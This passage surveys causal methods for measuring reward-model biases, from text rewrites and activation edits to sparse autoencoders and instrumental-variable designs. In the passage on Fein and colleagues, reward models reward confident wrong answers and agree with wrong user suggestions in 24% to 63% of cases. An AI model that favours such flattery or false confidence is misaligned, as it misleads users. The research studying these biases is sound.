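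The main experiments support the method in cases where the answer is known. As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. In another test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose output should hardly depend on length. They resampled movie reviews so that the share of long reviews among the positive ones rose from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate changed greatly and the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

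On several leading reward models, the naive estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than those from RATE, while the naive estimates for positive sentiment were smaller. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. They also found that a reward model built to correct an earlier one's length bias had improved less than the naive comparison suggested. Both conclusions depend on how much the rewrites actually differed in length.

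### Edits that search for features

RATE, which first circulated in 2024, can only test a feature that someone has already thought of. Researchers have since begun to automate the search for features as well. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to compare two responses to the same prompt and propose behaviors that might explain why the reward model scored one higher. Another language model then adds each behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. A proposal passes if adding the behavior raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Proposals that pass become the preferred examples in a further round of training for the first language model.

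They tested the result on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three proposals per pair. For a reward model called FsfairX, the figures were:

| Source of the proposals | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| RewardExplainer (4-billion-parameter version) | 65% | 59% | 48% |

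More than half of even the best proposals failed at least one of the two edits. An explanation that a language model judges plausible is weak evidence of reliance until someone tests it. The pass rates also don't measure the size of an effect, and each edit involves only one rewrite. If rewriting tidies the text and raises its score, the test that adds the feature becomes too easy to pass and the test that removes it becomes too hard. Requiring proposals to pass both tests partly guards against this.

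From 50 pairs scored by another model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six behaviors that they consider potential flaws: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, broadening the scope, assertive phrasing and precise statements of uncertainty. Some of the edits are tiny. One example of assertive phrasing changes "can" to "should" in "You can expect around 70% accuracy".

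Fein and colleagues took the opposite approach and tested a short list of suspected biases with fixed edits. To test for uncertainty, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of an answer. This avoids the side effects of rewriting, because the template changes nothing else. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Changing the position of the correct option in a list also affected the models' choices, with deviations of 2% to 28%.

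The study tested for sycophancy by adding a user's suggestion to the prompt, using only questions that the reward model answered correctly without one. When the suggested answer was wrong, the reward models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. These are causal effects on the score, because the suggestion was the only change. Scores also correlated with how typical a response's writing style was of a particular language model, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. This evidence is weaker because the study did not edit the style of any response, so the correlation could be due to content.

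### Changing the activations

Instead of editing the text, one can edit the numbers that the reward model computes from it. Fein and colleagues ran pairs of verbose and concise correct answers through a reward model and recorded the activations in its last layer. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then replaced each activation vector h with

h − (p·h)p,

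which removes whatever part of h lies along p. If scores no longer rise or fall with length after this, the model's reliance on length must have run mainly through that direction.

For their older model, the correlation between score and length on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For a newer model that penalized verbose answers, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as intended, because that model had overcorrected. Average accuracy on the benchmark hardly changed (70.1% before and 69.3% after). The same procedure worked to varying degrees for hedging and position, but not for sycophancy. Removing the agreement direction could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses. They infer that these models represent agreement along the same direction as information the models need to judge answers.

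Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, present CIRM, a method that intervenes on individual neurons. It covers five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and the overlap in wording between response and prompt. They use 500 examples to find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with each feature, positively or negatively. When the model scores a new response, they fix these neurons at their median values. Any difference in score between two responses then comes through the rest of the network, and in causal terms this difference is a controlled direct effect.

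The results are mixed. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the response with the more elaborate style is correct in the easy pairs and incorrect in the hard pairs.

| Reward model | Share of neurons fixed | Easy pairs, before and after | Hard pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 1.7% | 86.7% → 86.2% | 45.7% → 47.6% |
| FsfairX | 0.085% | 88.4% → 89.0% | 49.8% → 49.0% |

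A model that ignored style would do equally well on both kinds of pair. After the intervention, the gap of about 40 points is almost as large for GRM and slightly larger for FsfairX. When Shinoda and colleagues used the models to choose between responses, the intervention reduced how often GRM chose the longer one from 54.9% to 51.7%. For FsfairX the figure stayed at about 63%. Either FsfairX relies on length through other neurons, or the 1,900 they fixed were too few. Correlation with length is a poor guide to which neurons matter, because a neuron can track length without affecting the score. The intervention did improve most measures of the language models they later trained on the reward models' choices, but those measures came from AI judges.

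### Sparse autoencoder features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to edit one feature at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network meant to separate them. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from that list. The network is trained to rebuild the vector accurately while keeping few entries nonzero. Each entry is a candidate feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it. They can then set an entry to zero (ablate it) or multiply it (amplify it), rebuild the vector, and run the rest of the reward model on the result.

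Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SteerRM* for Markdown, the markup that produces bold text, headings and lists. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown and one without, and selected the ten entries whose values were most strongly and consistently higher with Markdown. Many of the top entries respond to recognizable symbols, such as the asterisks around bold text. Setting the ten entries to zero in six reward models raised accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench by 7.3 points on average and lowered it on the easy pairs by 5.1. Accuracy fell by only 1 point when both responses had the same format.

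The gap between easy and hard pairs thus shrank from about 42 points to about 29, which suggests these entries account for roughly 30% of the models' reliance on style in this benchmark. The estimate is rough because Sun and colleagues replaced the original activations with rebuilt ones, and rebuilding alone changed the scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points. Comparing rebuilt activations with and without the entries would isolate the entries' effect.

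Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder edit, subtracting the average difference between activations with and without Markdown from the activations of every response. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. They attribute the drop to the average difference mixing format with quality. There may be another reason. If the rest of the network were linear, subtracting the same vector from every response would change all scores equally and preserve every ranking. The drop must therefore come from nonlinear processing of the altered activations, and may reveal little about how the model treats Markdown in ordinary text.

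Reliance also differs between models that share the same features, so measuring it in one reward model doesn't establish it for another. When Sun and colleagues ablated the entries they had found in one reward model in a second model, Tulu, accuracy fell from 92% to 54% on the easy pairs and rose from 34% to 62% on the hard pairs.

Amplification is easiest to interpret in a model built for it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a reward model whose score is simply a weighted sum of sparse autoencoder entries,

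score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … ,

where zᵢ is the activation of entry i and wᵢ its weight. Multiplying a weight by c changes the score by exactly (c − 1)wᵢzᵢ. When they did this for an entry associated with safety, the scores of preferred responses to safety-related prompts rose and the other scores barely moved. Given the formula, the rise itself was certain for any active entry with a positive weight. What the experiment adds is evidence about where the entry is active, namely in preferred responses to dangerous requests and seldom elsewhere. The exact accounting also applies only to this specially built model and not to the ordinary reward models that developers already use.

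Finding a feature doesn't show that the reward model relies on it. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) ranks the entries of a sparse autoencoder by how much more active they are in chosen than in rejected responses, or the reverse. This ranking is a good way to find candidates, but it only measures correlation, and an entry's activity can differ between chosen and rejected responses even if the later layers of the reward model don't use it.

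### When an edit reflects normal operation

A large effect from amplifying a feature does not prove that the model uses the feature on ordinary text. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examined this in language models rather than reward models. One published feature is active when a question is about an entity unknown to the model, and amplifying it strongly makes the model decline to answer. But when Che and Li copied the feature's natural value from a question about an unknown entity into a matching question about a known one, the model moved only a small part of the way towards declining. The strong effect appeared only at values that ordinary questions never produce.

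Che and Li's tests also apply to reward models. Suppose a plain response scores 1.0 and the same response with Markdown scores 2.0. Copying the formatting feature's value from the Markdown version into the plain one raises the score to 1.3, so the feature is sufficient for 30% of the difference. Copying the plain value into the Markdown version lowers the score to 1.9, so removing the feature eliminates only 10% of the difference. The two percentages can differ when several features carry the same information and the others make up for the missing one. Che and Li therefore add a third test, in which they disturb an earlier layer and then restore the feature. If the disturbance lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.2 and restoring the feature raises it to 1.6, half of the disturbance's effect on the score acted through the feature.

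By this standard, setting a Markdown entry to zero is a fairly mild edit, since zero is a plausible value for it in plain text. Fixing a single neuron at its median is also mild, but fixing thousands at once may create a combination of activations that no text produces. Editing the text avoids this problem because the edited text itself produces the activations.

### What moves the score and what moves people

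These experiments all measure effects on the reward model's score, not on human-judged quality. The researchers, or the language models that assist them, decide which effects count as flaws, and they do not always agree. He et al. list a preference for precise statements of uncertainty among the potential flaws of a reward model, while Fein et al. consider it a flaw when a reward model prefers a confident wrong answer to a hedged one. Both may be right about the phrases they tested, but only human ratings could show whether people share these preferences. Human ratings are also needed to interpret the accuracy that Sun et al. lost on the easy pairs. They attribute the loss to removing a shortcut, which may be right, but some readers may find a well-formatted answer easier to use.

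Suppose headings add 0.5 points to a reward model's score, as measured by RATE. The result would be the same whether headings help readers, annoy them or make no difference. Removing this reliance would improve the reward model if headings annoy readers or make no difference, but damage it if they help.

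## Using the randomness of a language model's sampling

To find out whether headings help readers, we need to compare ratings when chance decides who reads a response with headings. A language model's sampling provides this randomness, since the same prompt may produce headings on one run and plain paragraphs on the next. In July 2026, Athey and colleagues published a method for estimating causal effects from this kind of randomness. In their main example, a language model writes several versions of a loan request, a reader sees one, and the outcome is whether the reader recommends the loan. The same method works for a chatbot's responses and their ratings.

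### Comparing ratings within pairs

The method needs something that ordinary logs leave out: a response that the rater could have seen but did not. It has four steps:

1. For each prompt, log the response the rater saw, the rating, and one response that the system could have shown instead.
2. Measure the feature in both responses.
3. Keep the discordant pairs, in which one response is high in the feature and the other low. Drop the ties.
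4. Take the average rating in pairs where the rater saw the high response, and subtract the average rating in pairs where the rater saw the low one.

Nobody rates the unshown response. Its only use is to tell us what kind of pair a rating came from.

The method's main assumption is that, given the two candidate responses, the ratings they would get and the rater's characteristics, each response has a probability of 1/2 of being shown. The assumption does not restrict how the two became candidates. For example, a chatbot may write longer answers for people who like long answers, so those people will often have two long candidates. But among people with one long and one short candidate, both are equally likely to be shown.

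Write Y for the rating of the shown response and Y′ for the rating that the unshown one would have received. Let V and V′ be 1 if the corresponding response is high in the feature and 0 if it is low. For such a feature, the paper's first theorem says that

average of Y − Y′ when V = 1 and V′ = 0

equals

average of Y when V = 1 and V′ = 0, minus average of Y when V = 0 and V′ = 1.

The first expression includes ratings that nobody gave, while the second uses only observed ratings. They are equal because swapping the shown and unshown responses doesn't change any probabilities. The missing ratings of low responses therefore have the same average as the ratings low responses received in pairs where the low response was shown and the high one wasn't. The theorem also covers numerical features. For example, it can compare pairs in which the shown response is 50 words longer with pairs in which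 it is 50 words shorter.

Athey and colleagues call the result a conditional treatment-averaged causal effect. This bundled effect is averaged over both the raters and the pairs of responses the system produces for them. Dividing it by the average difference in the feature gives an effect per unit, the same ratio as in Mendelian randomization. An analyst can also estimate the effect separately by topic, or by any property of the pair that is the same whichever response is shown, such as average length. Splitting the data by a property of the shown response alone would undo the randomization, because the coin flip also determined that property.

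Athey and colleagues support the method with proofs and a simulated linear example, not with data on real ratings. In the example, a recommender picks the two loan requests that best match each reader's tastes and shows one at random. A plain regression on the shown request overstates the effect of concrete writing, because the readers who like it are more generous and are shown more of it. Controlling for readers' known tastes removes this bias only if the recommender matches on nothing else. The matching doesn't affect the within-pair comparison, because both requests were candidates for the same reader.

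### A worked example

In a made-up example, a chatbot answers 1,000 prompts, and one rater scores each answer out of 10. The log also contains one unshown answer per prompt.

| Shown | Unshown | Number of ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | 300 | 7.0 |
| Long | Short | 200 | 6.4 |
| Short | Long | 200 | 6.1 |
| Short | Short | 300 | 5.5 |

Someone who ignores the unshown answers finds an average of 6.76 for long answers and 5.74 for short ones, a gap of 1.02. The discordant pairs give 6.4 − 6.1 = 0.30. The naive gap is a mixture of two comparisons,

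0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × (7.0 − 5.5) = 0.12 + 0.90 = 1.02,

where 0.4 is the share of discordant pairs. The 1.5 points between the two kinds of tie come from different prompts and different raters, and we can't tell how much of that gap length causes. Keeping the ties and counting each as a difference of zero doesn't help either, since it dilutes the estimate to 0.12.

If the standard deviation of ratings within each group is 2, the standard error of the within-pair estimate is 2 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.20. The 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with no effect of length. The naive gap has a standard error of only 0.13 and would look very convincing.

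Athey and colleagues also propose a placebo test, which regresses the rating on the feature of the shown response and the same feature of the unshown one. The rater never saw the unshown response, so any coefficient on it must reflect selection, meaning that either the people and prompts that get long answers differ from the rest, or length is correlated with some other feature of the shown answer. In the table, the coefficient is 0.9 for the shown answer and 0.6 for the unshown one. Both answers are equally informative about the prompt and the rater, so the 0.9 includes the same 0.6, and subtracting it leaves 0.30 again. The placebo result is evidence against the naive comparison but not against the within-pair one, which remains valid under this selection. Adjusting for topic would reduce the 0.6 only to the extent that topic explains the selection.

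If the developer sampled two answers to every prompt and always showed the longer one, instead of picking one at random as before, the average rating would rise by less than the effect of 0.30. In discordant pairs, half of the raters would have seen the long answer anyway, so the average there would rise by 0.15. Only 40% of pairs are discordant, so the overall average would rise by 0.06.

### Why fresh draws need equal weights

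If the unshown response is drawn independently from the same model and prompt, each response in a given pair is equally likely to be the one the rater saw. Let p(a) be the probability that the model generates response a. The chance of showing a and logging b unshown is p(a)p(b), and the chance of showing b and logging a unshown is p(b)p(a). These are equal even if the model is a thousand times more likely to generate a than b.

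The same holds for features. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers to a prompt are long. Two independent draws are then both long 64% of the time and both short 4% of the time. The shown answer is long and the unshown one short 16% of the time, and the reverse is equally likely. Ratings from these discordant pairs therefore need equal weights.

It is tempting to use inverse-probability weights instead, that is, to divide each rating by the probability of the kind of answer shown, 0.8 for long and 0.2 for short. A simple test exposes the mistake. If every answer gets a rating of 5, length has no effect, and equal weights give 5 − 5 = 0. Inverse-probability weights give

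½ × 5/0.8 − ½ × 5/0.2 = 3.1 − 12.5 = −9.4.

These weights are meant for a different design, in which the system first fixes two candidates and then chooses between them at unequal odds. If it shows the long one 80% of the time, then 80% of the ratings in discordant pairs are for long answers. When long and short answers are both rated 5, the weighted difference is 0.8 × 5/0.8 − 0.2 × 5/0.2 = 0, which is correct because the ratings are equal.

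Athey and colleagues treat the two designs as one. Their section on unequal probabilities describes a fixed pair of responses whose probabilities add up to 1. The weights there are right if the probability in the formula is that of showing the high-feature response. (The text defines it as the probability of whichever response the person received, which would make the weight for low-feature responses wrong.) In a later section, they consider systems that do not record the probabilities, and estimate them by running the system again. This works if each run repeats the choice within the same fixed pair, as when a ranking algorithm chooses again between the same two rental listings. But they also give the example of rerunning a language model on the same prompt, which produces new responses. They then count such a response as the other half of the pair and still divide by the model's overall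 frequency of high-feature responses. For discordant pairs of fresh draws, this gives the −9.4 above.

With fresh draws, keeping only discordant pairs already corrects for long answers being more common, so weighting those pairs corrects for it twice. An analyst who prefers inverse-probability weights can instead apply them to all the ratings, including ties, and the test with constant ratings again gives zero.

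Rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 in each group would pass the test with constant ratings, but the error comes back when prompts differ. In another constructed example, half of the prompts produce long answers 80% of the time and always get a rating of 7, and the other half produce them 20% of the time and always get a 5. Length again has no effect. The estimates are:

| How the pairs arise | Equal weights | Rescaled inverse-probability weights |
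|---|---|---|
| Two fresh draws | 0 | −1.2 |
| Fixed pair, with the long answer shown 80% or 20% of the time | +1.2 | 0 |

Some logs fit neither description, for instance if the unshown response comes from a newer version of the model. If the shown response comes from the distribution p and the unshown one from g, the odds that the rater saw a rather than b are p(a)g(b) to p(b)g(a). The odds are even when p and g are the same. Otherwise the analyst has to weight by these odds or redraw the unshown responses from the original model. Athey and colleagues note that providers keep most but not all of their older models available, whereas anyone who runs an open model can keep it indefinitely.

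### Replaying the model

Athey and colleagues suggest a calibration check that uses replays to test whether the logged answers were sampled the way the analyst assumes. Among prompts for which 70% of the replays are long, about 70% of the shown answers should have been long, so a regression of the shown answer's feature on that feature's frequency in the replays should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A change in the model, prompt or temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is) would tend to break this pattern.

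The check is misleading with few replays, because the replay frequency is then a noisy estimate of the true frequency. For the two kinds of prompt in the table above, the expected slope is 0.36 with one replay per prompt and 0.85 with ten, even though nothing is wrong. The check also doesn't show which weights to use, because it can succeed with either fresh draws or fixed pairs. Running the same regression on only the discordant pairs distinguishes the two cases. With fresh draws, the share of these pairs in which the rater saw the long answer stays at 50% whatever the replay frequency, whereas with fixed pairs it rises one for one with that frequency.

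For fixed pairs with unknown odds, the paper proposes estimating each weight by rerunning the choice until the kind of response that the person saw has come up r times. If that takes T runs, T/r is on average exactly 1/P, where P is the probability of that kind of response. Dividing by a frequency from a set number of replays would overstate the weight on average, since small frequencies produce very large weights. With P = 0.2 and r = 5, the method takes 25 runs on average, and T/r averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Athey and colleagues estimate that this adds a few percent to the variance when r is between five and ten. The increase can be larger, because the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1 + (1 − P)/r, which is a 16% increase in this example. They also exclude cases in which one response is almost certain to be shown.

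Fresh draws do not need these weights, but replays can still let the analyst collect fewer ratings. The analyst weights each rating of a long answer by the share of replays that were short, and each rating of a short answer by the share that were long. This is equivalent to pairing the rated answer with every replay, so few ratings go unused. If half of a model's answers to each prompt are long, using many replays instead of one halves the variance of the estimate. Each rating still counts as one observation, however many pairs it appears in.

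These weights also determine which prompts the estimate represents. A prompt that produces long answers with frequency q counts in proportion to q(1 − q), whether it is replayed once or many times. A prompt that produces long answers 95% of the time therefore counts about a fifth as much as one that produces them 50% of the time. The estimate mainly describes prompts that often produce both long and short answers, and the effect of length may be different for prompts where nearly every answer is long.

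### How many ratings the test needs

With m discordant pairs, one rating for each and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is 2σ/√m. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the usual 5% level, the standard error must be at most δ/2.8, so

m = (5.6 σ/δ)².

For σ = 2 and δ = 0.30, this gives about 1,400 discordant pairs. If 40% of pairs are discordant, the log must contain 3,500 ratings, 3.5 times as many as in the worked example. An effect of 0.10 requires about 12,500 discordant pairs and 31,000 ratings. A feature that is harder to measure than length requires even more, because labeling errors shrink the estimated effect.

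A researcher who collects new ratings can do much better than one who relies on logs, because generating text is cheap compared with rating it. The researcher can generate two answers to each prompt, measure their length, discard the ties and flip a coin to decide which answer of each remaining pair the rater sees. That requires 1,400 ratings instead of 3,500. (The pairs are now fixed in advance, but the coin makes the odds even.)

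Having each rater score both answers in a pair saves more ratings, because differences in how strict raters are no longer add noise. If the two scores correlate at 0.5, about 350 pairs and 700 ratings are enough. But raters who see two answers side by side may notice a difference in length that they would have ignored in a single answer. The result then reflects side-by-side judgments, which suits a reward model trained on comparisons but may not reflect what ordinary users experience.

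Predicted ratings can also reduce the number of human ratings needed. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026) combines human outcomes with an AI model's predictions of them to improve precision without introducing bias. For pairs, this means predicting a rating for both answers, averaging the predicted difference, and adding the difference between the average prediction errors for long and short answers. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier but do not bias it, so even the reward model under test could supply them. If the predictions account for 30% of the variance in ratings, the number of human ratings needed falls by roughly 30%.

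### Two samples from one model

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains real ratings of this kind, collected in 8,011 conversations that people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Up to four models answered the person's opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two sampled responses to each new message, and the person rated both. The two responses in each later pair therefore came from the same model and prompt, and the same person rated them.

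*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) used these pairs to check an analysis of the opening answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured twelve features of each opening answer, including length, relevance to the prompt and refusal language, and estimated how strongly each was associated with the ratings, controlling for the prompt, the model and the position on the screen. They then used these estimates to predict which of two samples from the same model a person would prefer. The predictions were right for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs (standard error 0.4 points), compared with 50% expected by chance, so the features associated with higher ratings across models are also associated with them within one model, though only weakly.

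An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points among opening answers (standard error 0.31), but only 1.84 more between two samples from the same model (0.16). The estimate for relevance also fell, from 3.69 to 1.12, and the penalty for refusal language fell from 2.14 to 0.81.

Confounding may account for part of the drop. Chen and colleagues had already allowed for some models being better than others on average, but one model may still understand a particular question better than another and also write more about it. Two samples from the same model differ less in this way. The drop may also have other causes. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep their answers to about 50 words, capped the answers at 256 tokens, and restricted some models to the five most likely tokens at each step. They report that two samples from one model were more similar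 in style, content and rating than answers from different models. If one standard deviation of length is fewer words in the later pairs, we would expect a smaller coefficient even without confounding. The later pairs also come from a different stage of the conversation and only from models that the rater already liked.

The 1.84 also differs somewhat from the effect that the within-pair method estimates. The average difference in rating between the longer and the shorter sample would be a bundled effect, because chance decided which sample was longer. The coefficient holds the other eleven features constant, which brings it closer to an isolated effect, but only as far as those eleven measures capture the rest of the text. Chen and colleagues present their results as conditional associations. Still, because chance decided which sample was longer, prompts and raters can't explain the 1.84,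 so it must come from length itself or something in the text that comes with it.

### What a random draw leaves bundled

A random draw selects a whole response, so in the earlier sky example, discordant pairs of fresh draws would give the bundled effect of length, +0.90, no matter how many ratings we collected.

If we know which other feature matters, it helps to compare only pairs of responses that are tied on it. Athey and colleagues show that a single random choice identifies the effect of one feature with another held fixed only in pairs that differ in the first and are tied on the second. In the sky example, where 75% of long responses and 25% of short ones contain many facts, 37.5% of the pairs that differ in length are tied on facts. Half of these tied pairs have many facts and half have few, so comparing them gives the isolated effect of length for an even mix of the two, which is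 zero here. We need to start with 2.7 times as many pairs to end up with the same number for the comparison. If long responses always had more facts than short ones, no pairs that differ in length would be tied on facts. Even tied pairs may differ in tone or structure.

Ben-Michael and Branson explain why this is a general problem. A representative sample of texts reproduces the correlations between their features, so the more closely a sample reflects what a model writes, the more it confounds those features. They propose that a researcher generate many texts with and without the feature, represent each as a list of numbers, and choose which to show so that the two groups have similar numbers without straying too far from the texts of interest. For length, this could mean sampling 100 answers to each prompt and selecting long and short ones with the same number of facts. Closer matching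 may make the selected answers less typical. Ben-Michael and Branson illustrate the design with two hypothetical experiments, on profanity in social media posts and on the faces of political candidates.

No list of numbers can capture everything in a text except the feature being tested. A complete description would include the feature itself, so no text with the feature would match any text without it. Lin and colleagues assess estimates that rely on such descriptions by their fidelity (how well the description captures the rest of the text) and overlap (whether texts with and without the feature can still match on it). A description that leaves out something raters care about produces omitted-variable bias. A single source of randomness can't remove this bias, but several instruments that shift the features in different proportions sometimes can.

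## Using randomly assigned instructions and system versions as instruments

A developer who needs more long answers than occur naturally can add an instruction such as "Explain your answer thoroughly" to the system prompt of a randomly chosen half of all conversations. Long answers will become more common in that half, although some answers would have been long anyway and others will stay short despite the instruction. Statisticians call this an encouragement design. It resembles a medical trial in which a random half of the patients are offered treatment and not all accept.

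### Encouraging longer answers

In a constructed example, 30% of answers are long without the instruction and 70% are long with it. The average rating rises from 6.00 to 6.12. Because chance decided which conversations got the instruction, the instruction must have caused both changes. If it affects ratings only by making answers long, the effect of a long answer is the ratio

0.12 / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.30.

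The calculation has to include the conversations in which the model did not follow the instruction. Dropping them would bring the confounding back, because the prompt affects which answers stay short.

Suppose the instruction also puts more facts into answers of every length, and these facts alone raise the average rating by 0.08. Only 0.04 of the increase comes from length, so the correct estimate of length's effect is 0.04/0.40 = 0.10. The developer can't detect the mistake from the ratings and word counts, because they are the same in both cases. The instruction's total effect is still 0.12, and exclusion matters only when the developer attributes that effect to length.

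Instructions to language models will often have such side effects. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a model learns which words go together in real texts, so an instruction about one concept may also shift others correlated with it. Fresh and Shin warn that an instruction to be empathetic may also change a conversation's length, its emotional intensity, how engaged people are and how much they trust the chatbot. An instruction to correct factual errors may change the tone and may make the chatbot seem more expert.

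If an instruction to be empathetic also makes the chatbot write longer answers, and people like the extra detail, the instruction affects ratings by a route other than empathy, and the exclusion restriction fails. Trust doesn't violate the restriction if it comes from the chatbot's empathy, because it is then a step between empathy and the rating. But if people trust the chatbot because of the extra detail, the restriction fails again.

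Researchers can at least look for side effects in the text. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports such a screen for a strongly worded prompt. It lists the features that the prompt increased and that a panel of judges tended to prefer, after adjusting for differences in word count. A check on exclusion would also have to list features that the prompt increased and the judges disliked, since these can hide a real effect, and it would still miss any feature that nobody measured.

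### Two-stage least squares

Analysts usually calculate the ratio by two-stage least squares. According to Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2022), in *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning*, the method goes back to a 1928 book by the economist Philip Wright on tariffs on animal and vegetable oils. Let Z be 1 if a conversation got the instruction and 0 if not, D the length of the answer (or 1 for long and 0 for short), Y the rating, and X anything known before the model answers, such as the topic. The model consists of two equations,

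D = a + τZ + cX + v,

Y = b + γD + dX + e,

where v and e stand for everything else that influences length and ratings, and are correlated because of confounding. The two stages are:

1. Regress D on Z and X, and use the result to predict D for every conversation.
2. Regress Y on the predicted D and on X. The coefficient on the predicted D is the estimate of γ.

In the example without X, the first stage predicts 0.70 for every conversation with the instruction and 0.30 for every other one, regardless of how long the answers actually were. The average ratings at these two values are 6.12 and 6.00, so the slope is again 0.30. Running the two regressions by hand gives the right slope but the wrong standard error, because the second regression treats the predictions as the actual lengths. Statistical software corrects for this.

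Unlike simple division, the regressions can handle several instructions at once and use X to reduce noise. If topic accounts for half of the variance in ratings, including it roughly halves the number of ratings required. Putting the number of facts in the answer into X to deal with the 0.08 would undo the randomization, because the instruction affects the number of facts. The regression would then compare answers with five facts with and without the instruction, and those with it probably come from simpler prompts.

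Two-stage least squares also assumes that the effect is linear and the same for everyone. *Deep IV* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) replaces both regressions with neural networks. The first network predicts the whole distribution of D, because an average can mislead when the effect is curved. Suppose that raters like 200-word answers best and an instruction makes half of the answers 100 words long and half 300. The average is 200 words, but no answer has the ideal length. The second network therefore learns a curve whose average over the predicted distribution matches the ratings.

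This flexibility comes with larger errors. In one simulation of airline prices, the average squared error was 0.32 with 20,000 data points. The same kind of network had an error of 0.20 when the simulation assigned prices at random, so no instrument was needed.

### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it hardly changes the feature. With a single instruction, the main consequence is noise. If ratings have a standard deviation of σ and the instruction changes the share of long answers by s, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ requires

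N = (5.6 σ / (sδ))²

ratings, half of them with the instruction. For σ = 2, δ = 0.30 and s = 0.40, that is about 8,700. An instruction that raised the share of long answers by only 10 points would require 16 times as many, or about 139,000.

With many weak instruments the estimate is also biased towards the naive comparison. Suppose that a developer tries 100 wordings of the instruction, each on 10 answers. The true share of long answers averages 50% and varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a variance of 0.010. With only 10 answers per wording, chance adds a variance of about 0.024. So 71% of the variation in the observed shares has nothing to do with the wording. A wording that got many long answers by chance probably got many prompts that call for long answers, and this part of the variation is as confounded as the original log. If the true effect is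 0.30 and the naive gap is 1.02, as in the earlier chatbot log, two-stage least squares gives on average about

0.29 × 0.30 + 0.71 × 1.02 = 0.81.

With 250 answers per wording, the part due to chance falls to 9% and the estimate to 0.36.

A common check is the first-stage F-statistic, which here is the variance of the observed shares divided by the variance that chance alone would produce. F is about 1.4 with 10 answers per wording and about 11 with 250. In this example, 1/F of the confounding remains in the estimate, so meeting the usual rule of thumb that F should be at least 10 leaves at most about a tenth of it.

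Neural networks make the problem worse. Hartford and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the instrument has no effect on the feature but a powerful first network memorizes the value of D for each data point. The second network then reproduces the naive regression. They recommend testing the first network on data it has not seen. A network that has only memorized its training data does badly on this test. The best network predicts the same distribution for every data point, which leads to the correct conclusion that the data contain no evidence of an effect.

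Unlike researchers in most fields, a developer can generate thousands of unrated answers with each wording and use them to measure the share that are long. The first-stage errors are then tiny and unrelated to the ratings, so the bias towards the naive gap disappears, although the ratings are as noisy as before.

### Which responses the estimate describes

If the instruction never makes an answer shorter, the conversations in the example fall into three groups: 30% get a long answer with or without the instruction, 30% get a short answer either way, and 40% get a long answer only with the instruction. Under exclusion, the instruction has no effect on ratings in the first two groups, so the whole 0.12 comes from the third. The average effect of length in that group is 0.12/0.40 = 0.30, which econometricians call a local average treatment effect. It doesn't apply to questions that get a short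 answer, or a long one, regardless of the instruction.

The assumption that the instruction never works in reverse is called monotonicity. It could fail if a request for thoroughness sometimes led the model to ask a short clarifying question instead of giving a long answer. Suppose that the instruction lengthens 45% of answers and shortens 5%, for the same net change of 40 points. If length adds 0.10 to the rating in the larger group and 1.00 in the smaller one, the estimate is

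(0.45 × 0.10 − 0.05 × 1.00) / 0.40 = −0.01,

although length helps in both groups.

Opposite reactions occur in practice. *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (Friedberg, Yao and colleagues, 2022) studied how an ad's position in the LinkedIn feed affects clicks, using a past experiment with an automatic bidding method for advertisers as the instrument. Among the 30 ad campaigns with the most views, the method moved 47% up the feed and 10% down, and had no detectable effect on the other 43%. The paper estimated the effect of position separately for each campaign, so campaigns that moved up were not pooled with those that moved down, and limited its conclusions to the campaigns that the experiment had strongly affected.

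In conversations, users can also react in opposite ways, like the therapist and the troll in the earlier example. Fresh and Shin therefore recommend finding out how people experience an assignment before using it as an instrument.

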